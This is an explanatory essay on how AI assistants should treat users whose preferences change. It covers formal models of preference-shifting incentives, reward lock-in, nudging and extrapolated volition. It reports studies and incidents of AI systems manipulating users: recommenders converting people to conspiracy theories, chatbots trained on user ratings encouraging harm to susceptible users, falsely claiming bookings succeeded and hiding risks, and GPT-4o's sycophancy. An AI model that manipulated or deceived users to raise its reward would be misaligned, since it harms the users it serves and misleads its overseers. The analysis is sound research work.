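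Under a separate-selves rule, the assistant must first judge whether Alice has changed so much that she counts as someone else. If she hasn't, the assistant can treat her as it would under the whole-person rule. If she has, she can't cancel a promise that the assistant made to her earlier self. But her earlier self had no right to run someone else's life, so the instruction holds only if it concerns something that was the earlier self's to decide. If Alice writes a novel in her thirties and tells the assistant never to let her destroy it, the assistant has some reason to refuse if, in her eighties, she wants it burned. Her January instruction about fast food concerned what May Alice would eat, so it would lapse if four months had made her someone else.

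The rules give these answers in the cases above:

| Later situation | Whole person | Present stage | Separate selves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smoker begs for a cigarette | Refuse on Parfit's view, agree on Dworkin's | Agree, unless she wants help resisting more | Same as whole person |
| A patient without capacity refuses the psychiatric treatment they asked for | Treat | Don't treat | Treat, since it is still the same self |
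| The Russian wants his land back | Agree | Agree | Refuse, if the land was the young man's to give |
| Margo has pneumonia | Let her die | Treat her | Treat her if she is still a person |

The last answer is incomplete because philosophers disagree about what follows if dementia leaves someone who is no longer a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock give the earlier self something like a property right over whoever is left, much as people have a say over their own corpses. Margo, however, can still enjoy things, which a corpse can't.

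Whichever rule the assistant follows, it should ask the user at the start what would count as cancelling the instruction. She might say that a request at midnight doesn't count but the same request the next morning does. She should also find out whether the assistant or the company is making the promise. Parfit notes that someone who makes a promise can plausibly claim to bind only their present self, and developers may replace the assistant's model within a few months. If she wants the promise to last for years, she would do better to get it from the company.

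## What an AI learns to do when it is rewarded by changing preferences

A promise from the company may keep an assistant to Alice's old instructions, but it doesn't stop the assistant from changing what she wants. Developers can teach an assistant to do this by rewarding it for satisfying her, as happened with the one that soothed her worries about her health. Philosophers who compare January Alice with May Alice mostly treat the change as something that just happens to her, rather than something an assistant caused.

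Researchers had already warned of this, often in work on recommender systems, which choose what people see next on sites such as YouTube. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues introduced a general model of the problem, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, and used it to compare eight goals that designers might give an AI whose user's preferences can change.

### A model in which the person can change

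A Markov decision process is the standard model of an AI that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total. The dynamic version has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
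- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ.

Each θ describes a kind of person-stage rather than a date, since Alice could be in the same cognitive state in January and June. Each θ also includes moods and biases, because methods that learn reward functions from people's behaviour can't reliably separate them from preferences.

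A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. If all of Alice's possible selves favoured the same policy, the AI could follow it without anyone having to choose between those selves.

To say that an AI influenced someone, we have to say what we are comparing her with. Carroll and colleagues use a do-nothing policy, π₀, and call the way the person would develop under it the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if

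P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect of something else the AI does. The baseline for measuring influence is often hard to specify, because a news feed has to show something, and even listing posts by date affects readers.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

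In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his ordinary self. The two Bobs score its actions like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, which means that Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at that step. The first conspiracy theory gets a reward of −100 because ordinary Bob scores it, and each later one gets 100 because his opinion has changed by then. Over H steps, influencing him every time gives a total reward of −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing gives 10H.

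| Number of steps | Influence every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

An AI that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert Bob. Even if he hated the idea enough to set the penalty at −10,000 instead of −100, converting him would still give the AI more reward if it planned at least 113 steps ahead. Ordinary Bob could raise his penalty whenever the AI plans further ahead, but Carroll and colleagues reply that the other Bob could raise his own scores in return, and neither would ever have reason to stop.

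The real-time rule can even override a preference that both selves share. In another of their examples, a person's present self scores inaction by the AI at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20, so both would rather the AI did nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the influenced self uses bigger numbers. But a person's choices don't determine where zero falls on their scale, so we can subtract 20 from both of the influenced self's scores without changing its preferences, and the AI then has no incentive to influence the person.

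People can also disagree with treating two cases alike even when the scores are the same. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do now but will be glad she did once she has more energy. If Diana has the same scores as Bob, the two cases are mathematically identical. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these scores can give both results.

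### Eight objectives

Write r(θ, t) for the score that the person in state θ gives to step t. The eight objectives differ in which θ they use:

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Whose preferences count |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The self who lives through each step |
| Final | Σ r(θ_H, t) | The last self, for every step |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The first self, for every step |
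| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under π₀) × r(θ, t) | The selves the person would have had without the AI |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that don't influence the person | The self who lives through each step |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | The present self |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ*, t) | One self, θ*, that the designer picks |
| No self worse off | No single total | Every self the person could reach |

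Extrapolated volition is what a person would want after ideal reflection. It is a privileged reward whose θ* may be a self that nobody ever becomes.

Carroll and colleagues call the last objective ParetoUD. It accepts a policy π only if, for every reachable θ,

expected total of r(θ, t) under π ≥ expected total of r(θ, t) under π₀

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where switching to any other passing policy would not make one self better off without making another worse off. It never compares one self's scores with another's, so differences in scale don't matter.

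### Derek the poet

An example adapted from Parfit shows how serving the first self can go wrong, even though it seems safe from tampering. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score his life at −10 per step.

Under the initial rule, the assistant should make Derek a poet and keep him one. The later Derek would score twenty steps of this at −200, but the total the AI maximises excludes his score, so it would act the same way if each step were −1,000 instead of −10. The example also shows that an AI can have an incentive to move someone away from the very preferences it serves, since pursuing Derek's ambition destroys it.

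The table below shows the result under each of the eight rules, assuming that Bob starts as his ordinary self, Derek starts out ambitious, and the AI plans well ahead except under the myopic rule. Where several policies tie, it shows the one that seems worst, as Carroll and colleagues do.

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step, then stop |
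| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen |
| No self worse off | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Under the final rule, the AI converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because the new Bob scores his own conversion. The rule also produces an odd plan for Derek, in which the assistant keeps him writing poetry for as long as possible, then stops doing so in time for the ambitious Derek to return, look back and approve. If the assistant replanned at every step, the last step would always be in the future, so it would never stop.

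Both rules that leave Bob and Derek alone would also prevent a lot of good. The constrained rule forbids any change that wouldn't have happened anyway, so it would forbid most of what a therapist or teacher does. The rule that no self may be worse off allows some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

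Agreement like Taylor's is probably rare, because the rule gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose Alice's assistant could persuade her to despise exercise. Even if it never does, that possible Alice counts as reachable and could veto a plan to help the real Alice train for a race. The more selves an assistant could talk her into becoming, the less it would be allowed to do. Kanwal and Tran also object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

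### Reward lock-in, and static against dynamic alignment

If developers first measure Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, an AI rewarded under the initial rule keeps him one. If he reverts to his ordinary self, the AI's best move is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that an AI unnaturally holds someone to a particular reward function. They worry about a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man called Charlie. If he endorses his unhealthy ways of thinking at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him for his preferences again each month may not help, because the chatbot may already have kept them from changing.

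Another example is based on Overcooked, a cooking game, in which doing a task makes the human player like it more. A player who cares about delivering plates of soup passes an onion. A robot partner that follows the initial rule should stop the player from using the onion, even if using it would improve the team's score, because someone who starts to enjoy onions will deliver fewer plates. A robot that follows the real-time rule should instead block the plates until the player gives in and learns to like onions. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes onions gets more chances to do what they enjoy.

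An AI can serve "what Alice wants" in two senses, much as "the president" can mean one particular person or whoever holds the office. An assistant whose reward function is fixed in January is statically aligned, while one whose reward function updates daily is dynamically aligned. The rule of always using Alice's initial preferences is static, so its main danger is lock-in, where the assistant keeps serving those preferences after hers have changed. Dynamic alignment lets Alice correct the system in May, but the system has to keep monitoring her for changes, which takes away some of her privacy.

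A dynamic system's behavior also depends on whether it plans for future changes in preferences. If it does, and counts the scores of the selves it expects to create, it has the same reason to convert Bob as a system following the real-time rule. It could instead plan at each step as if Alice's current preferences would last forever. A system that does this would never convert ordinary Bob, though it would feed his beliefs if somebody else converted him. It would push Derek into poetry, stop once he hated it, and start again if his ambition came back.

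### Long and short horizons

The number of steps an AI plans ahead is its horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons create influence incentives under the real-time rule in a broad class of cases. The person has two possible reward functions, the AI can trigger a permanent change from one to the other, and nothing happens by chance. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

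r̄(π, after the change) − max r̄(π′, without the change) > ε

where π′ ranges over all policies that never change the person and ε is a positive number, then for every sufficiently long horizon the best policy changes the person. Changing someone may cost a lot at first, but the AI pays that cost only once and the gain continues at every later step. Bob doesn't strictly fit the theorem, since he can change back, but the arithmetic of his case works the same way.

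Keeping horizons short prevents some harmful influence, but not all of it. An AI can't learn a ten-step scheme if its training rewards only two steps at a time, and it has no incentive to influence people when the reward would come too late to count. But some influence is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. Clickbait gets a click now and makes the user trust the site less afterwards, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will keep serving it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make people addicted for the sake of later reward.

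Influence can also pay only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, it scores −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time, while doing nothing scores 1 per step:

| Horizon | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

A designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to make this system safer would create the incentive.

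It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last, and engineers keep retraining it on the results. It chooses only one video at a time, but if its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving like a system that plans the whole session.

### How real training methods fit the model

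Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to the objectives they most resemble:

| Training method | Closest objective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for recommenders | Real-time | Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment |
| Recommenders that maximise immediate engagement | Myopic | Later clicks don't count |
| Human comparisons of chatbot answers, if a step is one word or word fragment | Final | The rater judges after reading the whole answer |
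| The same comparisons, if a step is one turn of conversation | Myopic | Training scores only the next answer |
| Learning a user's preferences once, then training over long conversations | Initial | Later preferences never enter the score |
| Inferring someone's goals from demonstrations | Initial | The demonstrations come first |
| Correcting people's choices for known biases | Privileged | The designer decides what an unbiased self would want |

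The same chatbot training appears twice because the answer depends on what counts as a step, so the match reflects the modeller's choices as much as the method. The comparisons also rest on assumptions that rarely hold. The AI must be able to infer the person's cognitive state from what it observes, different people in the same state must change in the same ways, and the training data must cover the states users will be in. When these assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes many people's judgements from different times.

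Paid raters complicate the match further, because the person who scores a chatbot's answer is often not the person it will talk to. Training can then reward the chatbot for influencing raters, and any effect on users is indirect. Carroll and colleagues call their matching informal. It helps show roughly which self a method favours, but it can't predict how a particular product will affect its users.

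### Chatbots that learn from their users

The risk is more direct when developers train on ratings from users themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-trained chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted encouragement, and to say that a failed flight booking had worked, since users couldn't see the error.

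In a further experiment, only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting responded favourably to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

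Adding ordinary safety data, even up to three-quarters of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking case the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. When the researchers had a chatbot from the therapy experiments write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

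In the therapy results, the AI exploited what some users already wanted rather than changing what they wanted. A closer test of the 2024 model involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues designed the experiment so that users who went ahead became happier and gave higher ratings afterward. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and none of the users were real, but they point to a concurrent study in which training on human ratings led chatbots to mislead real people. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment neither supports nor refutes the prediction about long horizons.

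A deployed chatbot went wrong in a similar way in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report, says that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of other reward models. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users in trials liked it. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

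That explanation fits the clickbait case, in which a short horizon leaves out harm that comes later. The incident is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a widely used product worse for them. It doesn't show that the update lastingly changed what anyone wanted, though three days is a short time to find out.

Evidence that platforms change people comes from other studies. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US elections, people who deactivated Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies show that Facebook influenced its users, but not that an algorithm learned to influence them because doing so raised its score.

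### Constructive Alignment

In their 2026 paper, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and ask how to limit it. They think the 2024 model leaves out the layers of preference, such as urges and deeper values, and that it needs further principles for judging change. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, has the AI maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

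- Inner coherence: total conflict between the person's layers of preference stays below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by their preferences at the end, stays below a limit.
- Bounded influence: the person doesn't move too far from how they would have developed under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences don't increase on average.
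- Empowerment: the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

The endorsement constraint has the same weakness as the final rule, because Bob will endorse his conversion once he has been converted. The constraint on factual errors might protect him if the conspiracy theories are false and the system can detect that they are. It wouldn't protect Derek, because he could be talked into poetry without believing anything false.

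Much therefore depends on bounded influence. If d measures the distance between two preference states, the constraint is

gap at time t = d(expected θₜ under the AI's policy, expected θₜ under the baseline)

sum of the gaps over all steps ≤ B, and every gap ≤ δ

Because the sum counts every step, a change uses more of the budget B the longer it lasts. A shift of 0.3 that lasts ten steps uses 3 units, the same as a complete conversion (a shift of 1) that lasts three steps. An assistant could use more of the budget by helping Alice acquire a lifelong love of reading than by drawing her into a brief obsession.

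In the formula, δ limits the size of the change, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. If δ is 0.1, Alice can never end up more than 0.1 from the baseline, even if she changes gradually over forty years. A speed limit would cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The formula also has a loophole because it uses expected values. If θ is Alice's position on a political scale, an assistant that is equally likely to push her to either extreme leaves her expected position in the middle, so the gap is zero. This would count as influence under the 2024 definition, which compares the probabilities of all the ways she might develop.

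Kanwal and Tran only sketch the constraints, leaving other researchers to develop them and choose the distance measure, the limits and the baseline. They suggest that an AI tutor's baseline might be a human tutor, which would allow the AI to change a pupil about as much as a good teacher does. They say a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but not for helping someone with an addiction, because it would keep the AI close to a future in which the addiction continues.

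## Telling a change of mind from noise and from manipulation

A limit on how far an assistant may change Alice is useful only if someone can tell when she has changed. This is hard because people often give different answers to the same question within a few days.

Keswani and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as how many children they had to support, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 pairs, and people could do up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in random order so that people wouldn't remember the pairs. The results cover the 404 people who completed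 at least three sessions.

### How often people contradict themselves

For each repeated pair, the researchers measured how often people departed from their own most common answer. On average, people did so in between 6 and 20 per cent of showings, depending on the pair, and least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do so in about 34 per cent of six showings, rather than 50, because whichever answer happened to come up more would count as their most common one.

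These rates make a single reversal weak evidence of change. Suppose Alice gives her usual answer to a question 80 per cent of the time, and her slips are independent. Two of her answers will then differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Even if she gives her usual answer 94 per cent of the time, they will differ 11 per cent of the time.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency isn't just random, because it was greater for pairs a person found difficult, for people who weighed more of the facts, and for people who took longer to answer. But random slips would also be more common on difficult pairs. Under the standard formula linking scores to choices, the slip rate is 6 per cent when two options are about 2.75 points apart and 20 per cent when they are about 1.4 apart. So someone whose values never changed could produce roughly the same figures.

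There is better evidence of change in how people weighed the facts. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but slips at a constant rate wouldn't produce it. They then divided people into four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over time |
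|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied on fewer facts |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Relied on fewer facts |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept weighing many facts |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Kept weighing many facts, but changed how much each one counted |

The dividing lines are medians, so about half the participants had to count as "less steady" on each measure, however consistent people were overall. The first two groups may have simplified because they were tired, or because answering so many questions helped them work out what they cared about.

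AI models predicted the least steady group's answers less accurately than the steadiest group's, by 16 percentage points for small neural networks trained on one person's answers and by 5 points for GPT-2, a language model trained on everyone's answers together. Some gap is unavoidable, since even a perfect model of someone's usual answers will be wrong whenever they depart from them. A more telling result is that errors for the least steady group usually grew with the number of questions since training. This happened when the researchers trained the models on the first, third or fourth session, but not clearly when they trained them on the second.

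Two weeks of data can give a rough idea of how much people's answers vary when nothing much has happened to them. Before claiming that Alice at 40 has different values from Alice at 30, a designer should show that her answers differ by more than they would within two weeks. The data can't show how much values change over ten years, or whether they change gradually or suddenly. They also come from judgments about imaginary patients, made by the roughly one third of eligible participants who came back often enough.

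### Slips, second thoughts and pressure

Suppose someone is asked ten times to choose between the same two patients, and chooses patient A six times and patient B four times. If the four Bs are scattered, they are probably slips, and an AI should pool the answers as coming from one unchanged person and favour A. If the last four answers are all B, the person has probably changed, since a random order would put all the Bs at the end only once in 210 times.

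Why the person changed affects whose answer should count, but the ten answers alone don't show the reason. If they noticed that they had been misreading one of the facts, the earlier self made a mistake, and following B serves both selves. If they came to care more about patients with children, the two stages have different values, and the AI needs a rule for weighing them. If a chatbot pressed them after the sixth answer to favour B, the earlier stage may be the better guide to what they want.

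Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why people change, and that AI developers should also ask people for their reasons. That would expose many slips and misreadings, but people often repeat the reasons of whoever persuaded them. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the probabilities are the same. An assistant that chose the wording could therefore influence Alice while appearing only to check what she wanted.

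### Approval before, after and at both times

A more direct approach is to ask whether Alice approves of the change, but she may approve at one time and not at another. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, asks when people must endorse a preference for it to count as their own. If endorsing it while they have it is enough, a contented addict's desire for the drug counts. Requiring them to endorse it beforehand would exclude the preferences of many people who come to love an adopted child, because they didn't want that life until they had it.

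Economists and lawyers have debated a similar question about nudges. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others, such as listing salads first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

People often judge an intervention the same way before and after it. Sunstein (2017) gives two examples in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so his doctor sends him reminders. Ted wants to stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on cigarette packets help him do it. Both men approve of the help before and after they receive it. Cases like Ted's may be common, since 70 per cent of about 200 people in an informal survey by Sunstein said they had some problem with self-control.

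When approval does depend on timing, each of the obvious tests gives a bad result in some case:

| When the person must approve | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving. Vivid warnings put him off, and he is glad. | Forbids the warnings |
| After | A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt. They come to love the child and are glad. | Allows the pressure |
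| Before and after | Someone slightly prefers parenthood to staying child-free. As a parent they would value their life far less, but would value a child-free life even less. | Allows a nudge towards parenthood |

Jonathan's case is the easiest to explain away, because he may have underestimated the danger and might have approved of the warnings in advance if he had been better informed. But that explanation replaces his actual earlier preferences with those of an idealised earlier self.

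Later approval of a choice can mislead even when nobody applies pressure. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew adapts an example from Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

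The last case in the table is more debatable. In Pettigrew's example, a person scores parenthood 128 and a child-free life 120 before deciding, and 12 and 8 after becoming a parent. Both selves rank parenthood first, so the drop from 128 to 12 counts against becoming a parent only if the two selves' scores are on the same scale.

### When a nudge creates the self who approves

A deeper objection to asking people afterwards, raised by L. A. Paul and Sunstein, is that a nudge can lead to an experience that changes what someone values, and so create the self who approves of it. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they say that for life-changing choices the test may not pick out a single answer, because people might be happy either way. They suggest that measures of welfare might settle such cases, though such different lives may be hard to compare.

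The same thing can happen with small choices. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary starts on a cheap Bronze health insurance plan and prefers it. If she had started on an expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred that one. Sunstein replies that the test still excludes some options. If a cafeteria moves the salads to the front and Gretchen starts eating them but dislikes them, the nudge fails the test. The test would limit an AI less than a cafeteria, because the AI could keep talking to Gretchen until she liked salad.

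There is some evidence from real conversations that people can approve of an interaction even when it harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that might distort users' beliefs or in which users handed over value judgements or important personal decisions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of either got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

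They also found signs of actual harm. In about 18 of every 100,000 conversations, people had acted on the AI's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. Many had sent partners or relatives messages the AI wrote, and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 48 of every 100,000, people had adopted distorted beliefs, including conspiracy theories, and most of them still held those beliefs. So asking people afterwards whether they had regrets would have caught many of the messages but few of the distorted beliefs.

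Part of this contrast comes from the method, because regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify actions that went against someone's values. They could also miss regret, since they saw it only if the person returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Still, the people who kept their false beliefs are real-life versions of Bob, who approves of the conspiracy theories once the AI has converted him.

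### Asking the averaged selves

Pettigrew would keep the requirement that people approve both before and after, but change what approval means. Instead of asking what each self wants, he asks what the person would choose on his weighted average, using the weights they give their selves at the time. Here the present self has three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter:

| Person | Present self: child-free | Present self: parenthood | Future parent: parenthood | Average: child-free | Average: parenthood |
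|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would be a happy parent | 12 | 8 | 128 | 12 | 38 |
| Would be an unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 12 | 120 | 99 |

The average for a child-free life equals the present score because these people's values wouldn't change if they stayed child-free. The test allows a nudge towards parenthood for the first person and forbids it for the second. If the weights swap after the adoption, giving the parent three-quarters, parenthood scores 98 for the first person and 41 for the second, and the test still allows the nudge only for the first.

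The first result is surprising because Pettigrew originally used the happy parent as an objection to asking people only afterwards. It seemed illegitimate for a government to push someone into a life they didn't want, yet his own test permits the push as long as the future self has more than a thirtieth of the weight. He can reply that the nudge now serves what the person wants overall. But the more enthusiasm a nudge creates, the more easily it passes, as with the assistant that could make Alice keener on emigrating.

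The test also requires knowing a person's weights. Pettigrew thinks a government could estimate them from what people say and from their past choices. If someone has never set any weights, he would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that the weights they would set favour it. Otherwise the nudger could choose people's goals for them. He objects to this mainly because governments, or others with great power over someone's life, could abuse it. A company whose assistant advises millions of people every day may have that kind of power too.

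The averaged test still doesn't deal well with the government that used subliminal messages and blackmail. Pettigrew asks both whether people are glad of the result and whether they are glad they were nudged, so someone who hates manipulation can count it against the outcome. But suppose the person who would be a happy parent takes 30 points off parenthood for the manipulation before adopting, and forgives it afterwards. The average is then 0.75 × (8 − 30) + 0.25 × 128 = 15.5, which is still more than 12.

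### Judging how the change came about

We could instead judge the process that changed someone's values. Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. On Ammann's account, the legitimacy of a change is separate from whether the new values are good. It depends mainly on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

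Ammann illustrates this with three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system repeatedly suggests videos about it. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, although they end up with the same taste. Finley's case is in between. Nobody forced him to watch, but he never set out to learn about jazz, and the system may have exploited habits he would rather not have.

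This helps distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, which look identical if we consider only their scores. An assistant could tell Diana that it is encouraging her to exercise and why, and stop if she asked. If it fed Bob conspiracy theories without telling him, he would have little chance to object before they changed his mind and he no longer wanted to. We can see this difference without deciding whether exercise is better than conspiracy theories.

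It would be more reasonable for the account to require that people can stop before they commit themselves, and that they know when that commitment will come. Daniel could abandon jazz at any point, but someone who freely decides to adopt can't decently change course after the child arrives. Being able to stop also offers little protection once someone no longer wants to. If the cult unlocked the doors after a year, Elsa might stay. An assistant should therefore check with Alice early and often, while she still has the preferences that might lead her to object.

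Children are another difficult case, because they direct little of their own upbringing. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change what smokers want. Most people approve of both. Ammann doesn't regard self-direction as a complete test, and studying parenting and education would be a good way to find out what else matters. One possibility is that a good upbringing leaves children better able to question what they learned, while the cult tries to prevent such questioning.

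Ammann's other risk, blocking legitimate change, is easier to overlook because nothing seems to happen. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that measuring a value makes people pay less attention to whatever the measure leaves out. Students who concentrate on their grades may stop noticing whether they are curious. In one of Ammann's examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant matches hobbies to his existing tastes, he may never try a hobby that would give him new ones. A human recruiter may discover while reading applications that the company needs a different sort of person, but software that scores applicants against fixed criteria won't.

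Such effects could also spread through a society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that widely used assistants could tie people to older values and slow the development of new ones. An assistant that avoided all influence would do little to reduce this risk, since it would keep serving George's existing tastes. An assistant could instead suggest something outside those tastes now and then, tell him it was doing so, and let him turn the suggestions off.

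## Extrapolated volition and the self it starts from

An assistant can ask Alice what she approves of now. But she may approve only because she is missing a fact or hasn't thought long enough, so the assistant could try to work out what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It concerns what an extremely powerful AI should do for humanity as a whole, but its method starts with individual people.

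One of them is Fred, who wants a diamond and guesses that it is in box A. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To extrapolate his volition is to work out what he would ask for under better conditions, of which the proposal names four:

- We knew more. Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
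- We thought faster. Someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky lets this clause cover thinking better as well as faster.
- We were more the people we wished we were. Fred wants to kill Steve, and says it is to protect others. Really he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition.
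- We had grown up farther together. People form their values by living and arguing with each other, so the AI shouldn't predict who Fred would become alone in a padded cell.

In principle, the AI would add knowledge to a detailed model of Fred's mind, let the model think for a year, or see what he believed "after growing up for fifty years". Knowing more and thinking faster mostly help Fred get what he already wants. Most of the difficulties come from the other two conditions, which can change what he wants.

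### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, though he calls them ad hoc. One is spread, which means unpredictability. If the AI can predict only a 30 per cent chance that Alice would want a banana tomorrow, her volition about bananas has a lot of spread.

Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's volition. Alice's volition is muddled if she wouldn't want the banana once she had it, but would complain if she didn't get it. Bykvist describes a more serious case: someone who would prefer being unmarried if they married, and being married if they didn't.

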